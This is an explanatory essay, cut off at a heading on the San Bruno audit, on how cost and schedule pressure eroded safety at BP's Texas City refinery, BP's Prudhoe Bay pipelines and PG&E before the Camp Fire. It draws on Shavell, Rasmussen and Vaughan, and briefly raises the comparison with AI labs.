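# Safety failures after financial pressure: industrial cases and the comparison with AI labs

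## How financial pressure reaches safety work

In safety-critical industries such as oil refining, electricity supply and commercial aviation, a failure of equipment or procedure can kill many people. Companies in these industries spend heavily on inspection, maintenance, training and testing, but they also face financial pressure from investors, creditors, competitors or budgets to spend less, earn more or finish sooner. After several disasters, including the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that cost or schedule pressure had weakened safety work well before the accidents. Companies and their critics often disagree about how much of the harm financial pressure caused.

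The same question now arises for AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They spend very large sums competing with one another, and some of their staff work to prevent harm that has not yet happened.

### Why safety spending is easy to cut

A firm that cuts safety spending saves money immediately, while any resulting harm comes later, is rare, and falls partly on other people. According to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. Serious accidents are so infrequent that managers struggle to put a value on preventing one, let alone defend that value to investors.

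A cut to safety work can benefit a firm and still leave society worse off. Suppose a firm can save $10 million a year by cutting a maintenance programme, but the cut raises the yearly risk of a major accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, an increase of 0.004. If an accident would cost the firm $1.5 billion, the extra expected cost is 0.004 × $1.5 billion, or $6 million a year, so the firm's expected gain is $4 million a year. If the accident would also cost outsiders $2 billion, the total extra expected cost is 0.004 × $3.5 billion, or $14 million a year, which is $4 million more than the cut saves.

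Courts can in principle close this gap by making the firm pay for all the damage. In the example, the cut stops being profitable once an accident costs the firm more than $2.5 billion. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Shavell modelled this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. A risk-neutral firm that must pay for any accident it causes, but whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead, so it takes too little care. If the invented firm is worth $1.5 billion, a judgment of $3.5 billion deters it no more than one of $1.5 billion. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

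A negligence rule reduces the problem because a firm that took proper care owes nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to take care. Liability insurance can also help if the insurer can check the firm's precautions and set the premium accordingly. An insurer can verify fairly easily that a safety device is in place, but it has much more trouble judging how well a utility trains its operators. Shavell points out that insurance may weaken the motive to take care in such cases.

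The manager who orders the cut is less likely to face an accident than the firm is, because the manager may leave before one happens. At a yearly risk of 1 in 200, someone who stays three years has a 98.5% chance of seeing no accident (0.995³), compared with 99.7% without the cut. Three years without an accident are therefore almost no evidence that the cut was safe, while the $30 million saved shows clearly in the accounts. Bonuses can make this worse, since they tend to reward what a company can easily measure.

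Three years is a realistic tenure for a senior manager. *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (2007) reports that senior managers at BP's operations in Alaska, where corrosion had damaged oil pipelines, had stayed roughly three years on average. Merritt, then chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, told Congress that turnover was even faster at BP's Texas City refinery. She said managers there collected the reward for meeting cost targets but "would be gone before the consequences".

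### Where the pressure comes from and what form it takes

Shareholders are the most familiar source of financial pressure. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used injury records from individual workplaces and found higher injury rates at firms that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as one would expect if managers were cutting costs to meet forecasts. But market scrutiny may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow.

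The evidence on lenders is just as mixed. Loan contracts usually include conditions called covenants, such as a ceiling on debt, and a borrower that breaks one gives the lender a say in how the firm is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety gets worse after such breaches and attributes this to cost-cutting that creditors impose. *From debt breaches to employee safety* reports that injuries fell substantially after breaches. They fell more where the bank had a good record on employee relations and took fewer risks itself, so the effect may depend on the lender.

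The evidence on debt is somewhat clearer. Cohn and Wardlaw found that when a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. They also looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and swings in the oil price. Injuries broadly fell when firms had more cash and rose when they had less. Cohn and Wardlaw concede that any one of these results has other possible explanations, but the three events affected largely different firms, so it would be something of a coincidence if all three results were biased in the same direction.

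Pressure can also come from a parent company. Consultants whom BP hired to study the Alaskan pipelines reported that the parent company set budgets through top-down targets, which local managers treated as "sacrosanct", and that budgets depended more on what was affordable than on what was necessary. Merritt passed on these findings but had not investigated the pipelines independently. For utilities, a regulator typically limits the prices they may charge, which limits the money for maintenance, and between price reviews a utility may be able to keep unspent money as profit. Competitors put pressure on schedules as well as costs, because a rival's product can take customers who will not wait. Public bodies can face pressure from government. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official report on the loss of a space shuttle, traced some of the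 constraints on the US space agency NASA to decisions by the White House and Congress.

Safety work can come under pressure during a boom as well as when a company is short of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. High prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, apparently because time spent on safety was time not spent producing valuable ore. Injuries fell when a windfall raised a mine's cash flow without changing anything else.

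Staff feel financial pressure as production pressure, through output targets and deadlines, and hardly anyone is ordered to be less safe. A budget cut removes a project or a training course. Longer intervals between inspections save labour but leave wear undiscovered for longer. Postponing work that the company knows is due is called deferred maintenance. Outsourcing moves a task to a contractor, and often the expertise too. A fixed deadline shortens the last stage of the work, which is often testing, and thinner staffing leaves fewer people to notice problems. Several of these can occur together. According to Vaughan, in *System Effects*, NASA reduced its safety workforce while flying more often in the years before it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. It also relied more on contractors for safety, which left many of its own experts overseeing contractors from a desk.

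### Drift toward the limit of safe operation

Each of these measures may be defensible when someone adopts it. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave an influential account of how they add up in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured the people in an organisation as moving within a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically beyond the first, and the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second. The third marks the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can lead to an accident.

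Within the space, people can do a job in many ways and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give these variations a direction. Management pushes work away from economic failure, creating a "cost gradient", and staff find an "effort gradient" that leads away from overload. As a result, work is likely to move steadily toward the safety boundary, even if nobody intends it.

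People do not notice that they are approaching the boundary, because hazardous systems have several layers of defence. If a crew skips one check and the other layers hold, nothing happens. Whether they hold depends on what people in other departments have done to them, which the crew cannot see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment had made the ship heavier, it carried excess passengers, it had been transferred to the Zeebrugge route, operations managers were applying time pressure, and the docking procedure had changed. The people responsible were each trying to be cost-effective in their own area, and none of them could see the whole situation.

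Rasmussen concluded that safety campaigns create a counter-pressure that lasts only as long as someone keeps up the campaign. He thought it more promising to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there.

The model is persuasive as a description but harder to test. Rasmussen supports the claim of migration with court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters, but these cannot show how many organisations under the same pressure stayed well within safe limits. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the migration. The model's assumptions are therefore probably consistent with one another, but the simulation is not evidence about any actual company.

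### Normalization of deviance

Drift is more dangerous because even experienced people often do not recognise it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalization of deviance for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because none has yet caused harm. She developed it from the Challenger accident, in which the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Earlier flights had returned with damaged O-rings for years.

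*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a sequence that recurred from one shuttle launch to the next. Engineers found damage to the seals and treated it as a possible danger. After analysing it, they concluded that the seals could tolerate that much erosion and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and the new limit became the precedent for judging the next damage. Warning signs were easy to discount. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by several without any. Others looked like freak events, and when damage became frequent it came to seem routine.

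The presidential commission that investigated the accident had concluded instead that managers under schedule pressure broke rules and knowingly took a chance. Vaughan began with the same suspicion but found that several of the supposed violations had followed NASA's procedures exactly, and her verdict was "mistake, not misconduct". Engineers and managers had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk, until contractors' engineers objected on the eve of the launch because of the forecast cold.

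Money still plays a large part in Vaughan's account. Budget cuts had forced NASA to justify itself by its launch rate, and she argues that compromises between cost, schedule and safety came to feel like ordinary engineering. One booster manager told her about spending far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings, because a parachute failure meant losing an expensive rocket in the sea, whereas O-ring erosion "didn't have serious economic consequences". If Vaughan is right, the budget's influence will show in which problems people had time to study, and an investigator may never find a memo in which somebody trades lives for money.

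In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting that pieces of insulating foam broke off during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board applied the idea of normalization to both accidents. The NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter, so the board's report supports her idea less strongly than an independent finding would.

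### Process safety and personal safety

A company can drift in this way while its safety figures improve. Personal safety means preventing injuries to individuals, such as those from falls, and companies usually measure it by a recordable injury rate. Process safety means preventing rare, large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases. It depends on sound design, maintenance, working alarms and trained operators, and a plant can neglect all of these for years without its injury rate rising.

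The distinction between personal and process safety became prominent through the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which former US secretary of state James Baker chaired after the Texas City explosion. The panel concluded that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and that this gave it false confidence. It added that other companies also used injury rates this way.

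The same distinction limits what the statistical studies of debt, profit forecasts and metal prices can prove, because nearly all of them count everyday injuries. Exceptions include earlier research, cited by Cohn and Wardlaw, which found that serious airline accidents were more likely when operating margins were lower. But catastrophes are usually too rare for this kind of analysis, so the evidence has to come from reconstructing individual cases. The drawback is that investigators choose cases that ended badly and already know the outcome.

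### Questions to put to each case

An accident at a company short of money was not necessarily caused by the shortage. Establishing a connection requires identifying who applied the financial pressure and which decision caused it to affect the plant, the aircraft or the power line. A general climate of thrift is weak evidence, much weaker than a dated decision to postpone a particular repair with cost as the stated reason. It is also necessary to establish what physically failed, because a company may have underfunded one programme and had its accident in another. Knowing who gave warnings and who received them helps to distinguish a risk taken knowingly from the kind of honest misjudgment that Vaughan described.

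The hardest question is whether the failure would have happened without the financial pressure, since old equipment also breaks in well-funded companies and competent engineers make mistakes even with plenty of time. Rasmussen argues that in an organisation already close to the boundary of safe operation, preventing one trigger would very likely only have delayed the accident until another trigger occurred. On that view, one has to imagine the preceding years with a different budget or a later deadline, and ask whether the people in charge would have used the money or time on the thing that failed. Imagining only that the broken part had stayed intact is not enough.

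## BP: budget cuts before the Texas City refinery explosion

BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was the company's largest and the third-largest in the United States. BP acquired it in 1999 when it merged with the American oil company Amoco. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents, including BP's own audits, budgets and emails, so readers can trace specific spending decisions to specific pieces of equipment, which is rare in accident investigations.

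### The startup on 23 March 2005

The accident happened while operators were restarting part of the isomerization unit after a month of maintenance. The unit makes high-octane components for petrol. Operators were filling a 170-foot distillation tower that separates lighter from heavier liquid hydrocarbons. The liquid in the tower is normally about six and a half feet deep. The level transmitter, which sends the depth reading to the control room, could measure only the bottom nine feet. One alarm should have sounded at 7.6 feet and a backup at 7.9 feet.

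The night crew started filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded but the backup did not, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped filling with about 13 feet of liquid in the tower, left an hour early and wrote a single line in the log. At a morning meeting, managers agreed not to continue the startup because they believed the storage tanks were full, but nobody told the unit's crew. When the crew resumed at 9:51 a.m., the control room operator understood that he should not send the heavier liquid to storage, so he closed the valve that drained the tower. Liquid flowed in for the next three hours, and almost none flowed out.

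The operator had no working instrument that could have shown him this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later calculated the true levels:

| Time | Actual level | Level shown in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| After the night shift's filling | 13 feet | 8.95 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 feet | 8.65 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 98 feet | 8.4 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 feet | 8.0 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 feet | 7.9 feet |

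The one supervisor on shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. When the pressure rose, the operators assumed the tower was overheating and vented it. The control room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, and the Board thought fatigue had probably made it harder for him to question the readings.

At about 1:14 p.m. the liquid, expanding as a furnace heated it, spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the side to three relief valves. The weight of liquid in the pipe roughly tripled the pressure on the valves, and they opened for six minutes. The liquid flowed through them into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects emergency releases and vents to the open air through a stack. The drum overflowed, its alarm failed, and a geyser of flammable liquid rose about 20 feet above the stack. About 7,600 gallons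 came out in under two minutes and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling diesel pickup most likely ignited.

All 15 people who died were contractors in or near office trailers, and none were needed for the startup. The closest trailer stood 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there because the spot was convenient for maintenance on a neighbouring unit. The company's procedure called for a safety review that would have cleared the area before the startup, but the coordinator responsible did not know it applied.

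### Faults that supervisors already knew about

Before the startup, operators reported that the level transmitter needed repair. Supervisors decided there was too little time left in the maintenance schedule and put off the repair until the unit was running again. The sight glass, which lets staff check the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. A pressure control valve had failed to respond on 26 February and again on 22 March. That same day, technicians had begun testing the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. The supervisor then initialled the form as if the tests were complete.

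Operators had also grown used to overfilling the tower. In more than three quarters of the startups over the previous five years, they had let the liquid level rise above the transmitter's range, because the furnace could be damaged if flow from the bottom of the tower stopped. None of those startups ended in disaster, and BP didn't investigate them, which makes this a fairly clear case of what Vaughan called normalization of deviance.

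The decisions about the transmitter and the alarms show production pressure, but the stated reason for them was a lack of time, and maintenance can run late at a well-funded refinery too. The argument that money mattered depends on decisions made years earlier.

### The budget cuts

The cuts began under Amoco. In 2002 BP analysts calculated that the refinery's fixed costs had fallen by 52% between 1992 and 1999 and its maintenance spending by 41%. Fixed costs are those that do not vary with output, such as pay, training and routine maintenance. In 1994 consultants had told Amoco that it could save $22 million to $33 million a year by cutting 18% of staff at Texas City and a second refinery. This would leave "lean" crews, with nobody spare to cover absences or emergencies.

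After the merger, BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs across the company by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining told his managers to treat the target as a directive. One refinery manager thought the cut was unsafe after so many years of reductions and refused to make it in full. Texas City came close to the target within a year. It cut back on inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills, safety committee meetings and training. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% between 1998 and 1999.

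Two of these savings directly affected the control room. BP had employed one operator to run the isomerization unit from the control board and another to run a neighbouring unit. It merged the two jobs in 1999 and added a third unit in 2001. BP estimated that running all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 recommended a second operator during startups, but managers never applied this to the section that exploded. An experienced supervisor raised the matter again in November 2004.

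BP also saved money on training. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department for BP's sites in the area, of which Texas City received about 60%, shrank from 28 people to eight and lost half of its budget. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching, a change that the head of the department called "definitely a cost decision". The department had been asking since 2000 for simulators on which operators could practise startups and emergencies, but the refinery's managers had refused because of the cost. Operators received no training in the hazards of overfilling a tower.

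The financial pressure on the Texas City refinery came from how BP divided up its capital, not from a shortage of money. The refinery made a profit of more than $1 billion in 2004, the highest in its history. But BP aimed to limit investment in refining because the business was volatile, and in 2003 its planners complained that Texas City earned 10% of global refining profits while using 18% of the capital that refineries needed for environmental and safety compliance. Late in 2004, after three fatal or very costly accidents at the refinery that year, BP's refining executives set it a "challenge" to cut its budget by a further 25% for 2005. The refinery's manager objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it reversed.

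### The drum that never got a flare

The clearest link between money and the deaths is the blowdown drum. A flare system catches any liquid in a vessel of adequate size and burns off the vapour, so it does not release a flammable cloud at ground level. In its statement on the final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) held that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Engineers and planners had several opportunities to install one:

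- In 1991 Amoco's refining planners proposed eliminating stacks like this one. The company decided a year later not to fund the work separately, because regulators seemed unlikely to require it.
- In 1993 a larger project would have replaced all of the refinery's blowdown stacks with flares. Amoco dropped it because of the price, $400 million.
- In 1997 Amoco replaced the worn-out drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for a flare or something equivalent when it made a major modification.
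- In 2002 contractors designing a flare line for a new unit next door asked whether to make it large enough for the isomerization unit too. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller line and wrote that staff should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases".
- Also in 2002, a project to reduce emissions considered connecting the drum to a flare. The team could not do so without a study of the unit's relief valves, which budget cuts had delayed. The project's estimated cost then rose from $6 million to $89 million, and managers reduced it to what environmental law required.

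The $150,000 was only the difference in cost between two sizes of pipe, and connecting the unit would have cost more. Even so, this was a dated decision about the equipment that later failed, with cost among the stated reasons, and investigators seldom find such evidence. The explosion caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

The refinery kept the drum partly to save money and partly because its manager was unsure what future regulations would require. The industry's design guidance did not mention the danger of overfilling a tower or clearly warn against stacks that vented to the air. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, had cited the refinery for a similar system on another unit. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation in a settlement. Managers who wanted to save money could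 therefore tell themselves that the drum was acceptable.

### Spending rose before the explosion

Spending at Texas City increased between 2000 and 2004, and total maintenance spending rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, so BP did not simply keep cutting until the refinery exploded. A benchmarking firm's figures suggested that maintenance spending was higher there than at refineries of similar size and complexity, and in 2004 the refinery's managers adopted a goal of closing that gap by cutting maintenance by 25%.

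Merritt told Congress that most of the increase in spending went on environmental projects and emergency needs. The earlier rises came largely from budget overruns caused by unplanned breakdowns, and from new energy and environmental work. Much of the later rise paid for shutdowns and repairs after equipment had failed, including a fire in March 2004 that did $30 million of damage. Workers had found a thinning pipe during maintenance but left it unrepaired, and it later ruptured. Because emergency repairs are counted as maintenance spending, deferring maintenance can make a refinery look well funded, and a high maintenance bill is poor evidence that anyone is preventing failures.

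When managers decided to invest, they mostly chose other parts of the site. A 2002 study recommended an extra $235 million for maintenance, mostly for storage tanks, docks and utilities. It also proposed a separate study of the process units' needs, but BP never carried it out. Even with a larger budget, BP might therefore have spent the extra money elsewhere and left the drum without a flare in 2005.

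### What BP's managers had been told

The same 2002 study began when a new director found the refinery "in complete decline". Its reviewers counted more than 80 releases of hydrocarbons in two years and warned of a major accident. BP's head of refining asked how the site had got into such a state, and the analysts who answered wrote that its problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". They added that staff had accepted cuts without challenge, even when the cuts put safe operation at risk. Eleven days before the date of their report, the head of refining had told refinery managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager whose area included the isomerization unit told supervisors not to compromise safety, but also to stop all new training courses.

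In 2003 a maintenance review scored that part of the refinery below the minimum acceptable level on 22 of 24 measures. Staff there said that reliability improvements were usually what got cut when costs had to come down. Auditors described a "checkbook mentality" in which the budget was too small for the risks that staff had identified, and managers spent what they had instead of asking for more. Three workers died in two accidents at the refinery in 2004. BP staff who investigated that year's fire reported an environment in which people justified putting off repairs.

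The last major warning came from the Telos Group, consultants the refinery's manager had hired to survey its safety culture. They surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported in January 2005. Employees named pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing as the main causes of accidents. The consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The refinery's manager accepted the findings. In February, he and his staff presented them to senior refining executives, along with details of the 2005 cuts, and proposed restoring $41 million in the 2006 budget. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

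These warnings were about the refinery in general. Nobody predicted that the isomerization unit's drum would overflow, and a 2003 ranking of the site's 80 greatest risks did not include the unit. But the warnings show that executives knew the refinery's condition was connected to past cuts when they asked for another cut. A BP safety executive later said that the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because the personal injury rate had improved. Managers' bonuses also depended far more on costs than on safety.

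### Short tenures and few inspections

Few of the people who received these warnings stayed long enough to follow them up. James Baker's panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, including five between 2001 and 2003. The Telos consultants had never seen leaders change so often, and found that safety initiatives lasted no longer than the managers who launched them. They also heard that managers found it easier to put off spending on equipment than to let injuries rise, because injuries counted against them immediately, while an equipment failure might happen after they had left.

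The regulator, OSHA, had process safety rules that Merritt testified would have prevented the accident if followed, but it rarely checked compliance thoroughly. A comprehensive inspection requires a team of specialists and can take weeks or months. Federal OSHA carried out only nine such planned inspections between 1995 and March 2005, none of them at a refinery. Texas City had one planned process safety inspection, in 1998, under a local programme. Inspectors otherwise went there mainly after accidents or complaints.

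OSHA chose many of its inspection targets by injury rate, and the rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, so the regulator was relying on much the same misleading figure as BP's executives. Fines were no deterrent either. OSHA collected $77,860 from the refinery over the 20 years before the explosion, and at least ten workers died there in that period. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid $21 million.

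### Did the budgets cause the accident?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, production pressure and failure to invest impaired process safety at Texas City, and it listed inadequate resources among the root causes. BP denied that its budgets caused the accident.

Parts of the record support BP. Improving communication between shifts and moving the trailers would have cost almost nothing. The supervisors who postponed the transmitter repair were short of time, and the operators who overfilled the tower were following a habit unrelated to saving money. Amoco made many of the cuts and owned the refinery during three of the missed chances to install a flare. Spending was also rising when the accident happened.

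Most of these points concern what set off the accident, but the cuts did their damage mainly by removing protection against such mistakes. A second control room operator might have noticed that liquid was entering the tower and not leaving, and simulator practice might have taught the crew to suspect overfilling. Neither is certain, since a second operator would have seen the same false readings. The lack of a flare is a stronger argument that the cuts mattered, because a flare does not depend on anyone noticing the problem. With one in place, the same mistakes would probably have killed few people or none. BP's own investigators wrote in May 2005 that the refinery had missed chances to connect the tower to a flare in 1995 and 2002, when the work could have been done efficiently.

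The Baker panel was more cautious about BP's motives, finding too little evidence to conclude that the company had intentionally withheld money from safety work for budgetary reasons. This does not contradict the Board, since the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion and still criticised BP over resources. It thought that overtime at Texas City, which averaged 27% for operators and maintenance staff, was excessive and a sign of understaffing.

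An across-the-board percentage cut can also do harm without anyone intending it. An executive in London who asks for a 25% cut does not have to choose between a flare and a training course, and may never learn which one the refinery gave up. In 2002, BP's analysts found that past cuts had taken no account of what the refinery needed. On this evidence, budget decisions explain much of why the accident killed so many people, though they probably did not start it.

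### Prudhoe Bay as a second test

The same pattern appeared elsewhere in BP, which suggests that the trouble was not limited to an old refinery inherited from Amoco. In 2006 oil leaked twice from corroded pipelines at BP's Prudhoe Bay field in Alaska. At the request of a congressional committee, Merritt compared a report on the pipelines by BP's consultants, Booz Allen Hamilton, with the Board's findings on Texas City.

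She found "striking similarities". Besides the top-down budget targets, the consultants reported that BP had cut staff in the corrosion programme and postponed work to keep the pipelines sound. The oil had gradually begun to carry more water and sediment and flow more slowly, both of which increase corrosion, but managers kept treating the lines as low-risk. They were still using a corrosion strategy from the late 1990s, although internal auditors had told them in 2004 to review it. The corrosion team sat four levels below senior management, and the only explicit safety target in managers' performance contracts was the rate of recordable injuries.

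After three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, the company's own task force wrote that safety had been "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". Unlike Texas City, Grangemouth had never belonged to Amoco. The Texas City investigators found that several BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about the lessons from the Grangemouth incidents.

The Alaskan comparison is weaker evidence than the investigation at Texas City. The Board did not investigate the pipelines, and Merritt took the conclusions of the consultants' report at face value, without access to the witnesses or documents behind it. She was also comparing two failures, and a fair test would include BP sites that faced the same budget targets and had no accident. Still, the Alaskan evidence makes it harder to attribute the Texas City explosion to Amoco's legacy or to a few poor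 managers, because the same parent company set the budget targets in both places.

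## PG&E: postponed power-line maintenance before the Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Like BP, it made good profits in the years it put off maintenance. But PG&E is a utility, so public regulators decide how much its customers pay towards maintenance. On 8 November 2018 a worn steel hook broke on one of its high-voltage lines and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

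### How the hook started the fire

The Caribou-Palermo line runs through the Feather River canyon. It went into service in May 1921, and PG&E acquired it in 1930. Strings of insulators hold the live cables away from the steel towers. On tower 27/222, a C-shaped hook attached one of these strings to a plate on the tower's arm. As the string moved in the wind, the hook rubbed against the plate and slowly wore away.

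The California Public Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement* records the facts that PG&E and the commission's safety staff agreed on after the fire. Equipment at both ends of the line detected an electrical fault at 6:15 a.m. and cut the power. By then the hook had snapped and, according to KQED (2019), a live cable had swung against the tower and caused an arc. A PG&E employee saw fire near the tower at 6:30. The average wind speed at the company's nearest weather station was about normal for the line, but gusts reached 36 miles an hour.

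The regulator's staff examined the broken hook before the state fire agency took it away. They believed a smooth area of the break showed long-term wear and a rough area showed where the remaining metal had finally fractured. PG&E gave no opinion on this.

The fire burned 153,336 acres and destroyed 18,804 structures. State investigators found that a second fire had started the same morning, when vegetation touched a local power line near Concow. PG&E does not accept that this was a separate ignition.

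The official death toll is 85, but PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. According to KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020), Butte County District Attorney Michael Ramsey said he could not prove that the company had caused one of the deaths. PG&E also pleaded guilty to one felony count for starting the fire, for a total of 85 counts.

### Nobody climbed the tower

PG&E's maintenance manual required a yearly patrol by air and a detailed inspection from the ground every five years, for which inspectors typically used binoculars. Crews climbed towers on lines of this voltage only if a specific problem required it. PG&E inspected tower 27/222 from the ground in 2001, 2003, 2005, 2009 and 2014, and its records from January 2001 onwards show no climb.

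ABC10's *PG&E knew old power line parts had 'severe wear'* reports that prosecutors found no record of anyone ever climbing the tower to inspect it. News reports often say that the last climb was in 2001, which may give PG&E too much credit. Prosecutors also said that PG&E had once required crews to climb towers at regular intervals but later dropped the rule. Inspectors testified that they could not have seen the wear on the hooks and plates without climbing.

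Claims Journal (2019) reported that the regulator's staff concluded a climbing inspection could have revealed the worn hook, and that replacing it in time could have prevented the fire. The staff also thought PG&E had violated its own manual, which required climbing inspections where problems kept recurring. NBC Bay Area reported that the staff found visible wear on this tower's arms.

At some point, possibly before 2000, workers fitted new plates to the tower's arms. The holes in the original plates were worn where the hooks had hung. The workers were right next to the hooks and probably understood that the metal was wearing. But PG&E could not find any record of when the new plates were fitted, so later staff could not learn from the repair. The company also could not tell a federal judge whether the hooks were original. FBI metallurgists thought the broken hook could have hung there for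 all 97 years.

PG&E does not seem to have neglected this line more than similar ones. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that from 2001 until the fire, PG&E carried out ground inspections and patrols on it about as often as on similar PG&E lines, and found urgent faults at a similar rate. After the fire, PG&E's climbers and drones found 29 faults on the line that needed immediate repair and 495 less urgent ones. The line had more high-priority faults than any other line in the comparison. Exponent thought that age, design, long exposure to wind and the older inspection methods had probably all contributed. PG&E had therefore been inspecting all but its 500-kilovolt lines on a schedule that was unlikely to detect this kind of wear, and the windy canyon was one of the worst places to rely on it.

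In June 2018 PG&E ordered crews to climb and inspect every steel tower on the line. They had climbed about 80 by 5 November, but had not reached the tower where the hook broke on 8 November.

### Work that PG&E cancelled or delayed

Engineers had worried about the line for at least a decade before the fire. In 2007 one of them asked for $800,000 to replace a section, warning that failure was "imminent" because of the age of the towers and the cable. PG&E allocated $200,000, then cancelled the work in 2009. The project manager objected that the towers might end up in the canyon. In December 2012 a tower on the line collapsed and dragged down four others. An engineer recommended inspecting the remaining towers, but PG&E did not, according to the grand jury's report.

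Either proposal might not have prevented the hook from failing. The engineer who wrote the 2007 request was worried about the towers and the cable, and the money would have paid for only one section. New towers would presumably have had new hooks, but if tower 27/222 was outside that section, its old hook would have stayed. The inspection proposed after the 2012 collapse would have helped only if crews had climbed the towers, because inspectors using binoculars would have missed the wear again.

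PG&E also delayed a repair on tower 27/222. In 2009 it opened a work order to replace a connector there. The job was eventually due by 30 November 2015, but PG&E finished it on 18 June 2016 and recorded no reason for the delay. This is a clear case of deferred maintenance, but doing the repair on time would not have prevented the fire, because connectors and C-hooks are different parts. It is more telling that PG&E worked on this tower less than two and a half years before the fire and left the worn hook in place.

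The neighbouring tower also had a fault. In September 2018, an inspector noticed that an anchor meant to keep an insulator from moving had come loose, and PG&E gave itself 12 months to fix it. After the fire, inspectors found three problems with such anchors elsewhere on the line and marked them for immediate repair. The faults may have differed in severity, or PG&E's staff may have grown used to allowing a year for such repairs.

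### How a regulated utility earns money

A regulator usually sets a utility's prices so that customers cover its expected running costs, including maintenance, plus a return on its rate base. The rate base is roughly the value of the pipes, power lines and other assets that the company has built and not yet written off. In simplified form:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

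PG&E earns a profit on the equipment it builds but only recovers its costs for maintenance. Suppose shareholders have $1 billion invested in a utility, the regulator allows them a return of 11%, and prices include $100 million a year for maintenance. If the utility spends the full $100 million, the shareholders earn $110 million. If it spends $85 million, they earn $125 million before tax, a return of 12.5%. They can keep earning the extra profit until the next price review.

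Regulators tolerate this because it rewards companies for becoming more efficient, but neglected maintenance looks the same as efficiency until something breaks. The California Public Utilities Commission was aware of the risk. When it approved money for replacing old gas pipes in 1992, it expressed its "fervent hope" that PG&E would spend all of it on the programme. In a 2004 decision, it let PG&E use its approved revenue as it chose, but insisted that this did not authorise the company to defer maintenance.

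The same rules give a utility a reason to replace equipment instead of repairing it, because a new asset is added to the rate base and a repair is not. The grand jury found that PG&E routinely moved money for repairs into its capital budget so that customers would pay instead of shareholders. But this incentive cannot explain why PG&E cancelled replacement work on the Caribou-Palermo line, because it could normally have expected to earn a return on that work. Tight annual budgets are a more likely explanation, though the published findings do not establish why PG&E dropped the work.

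### The audit after the San Bruno explosion

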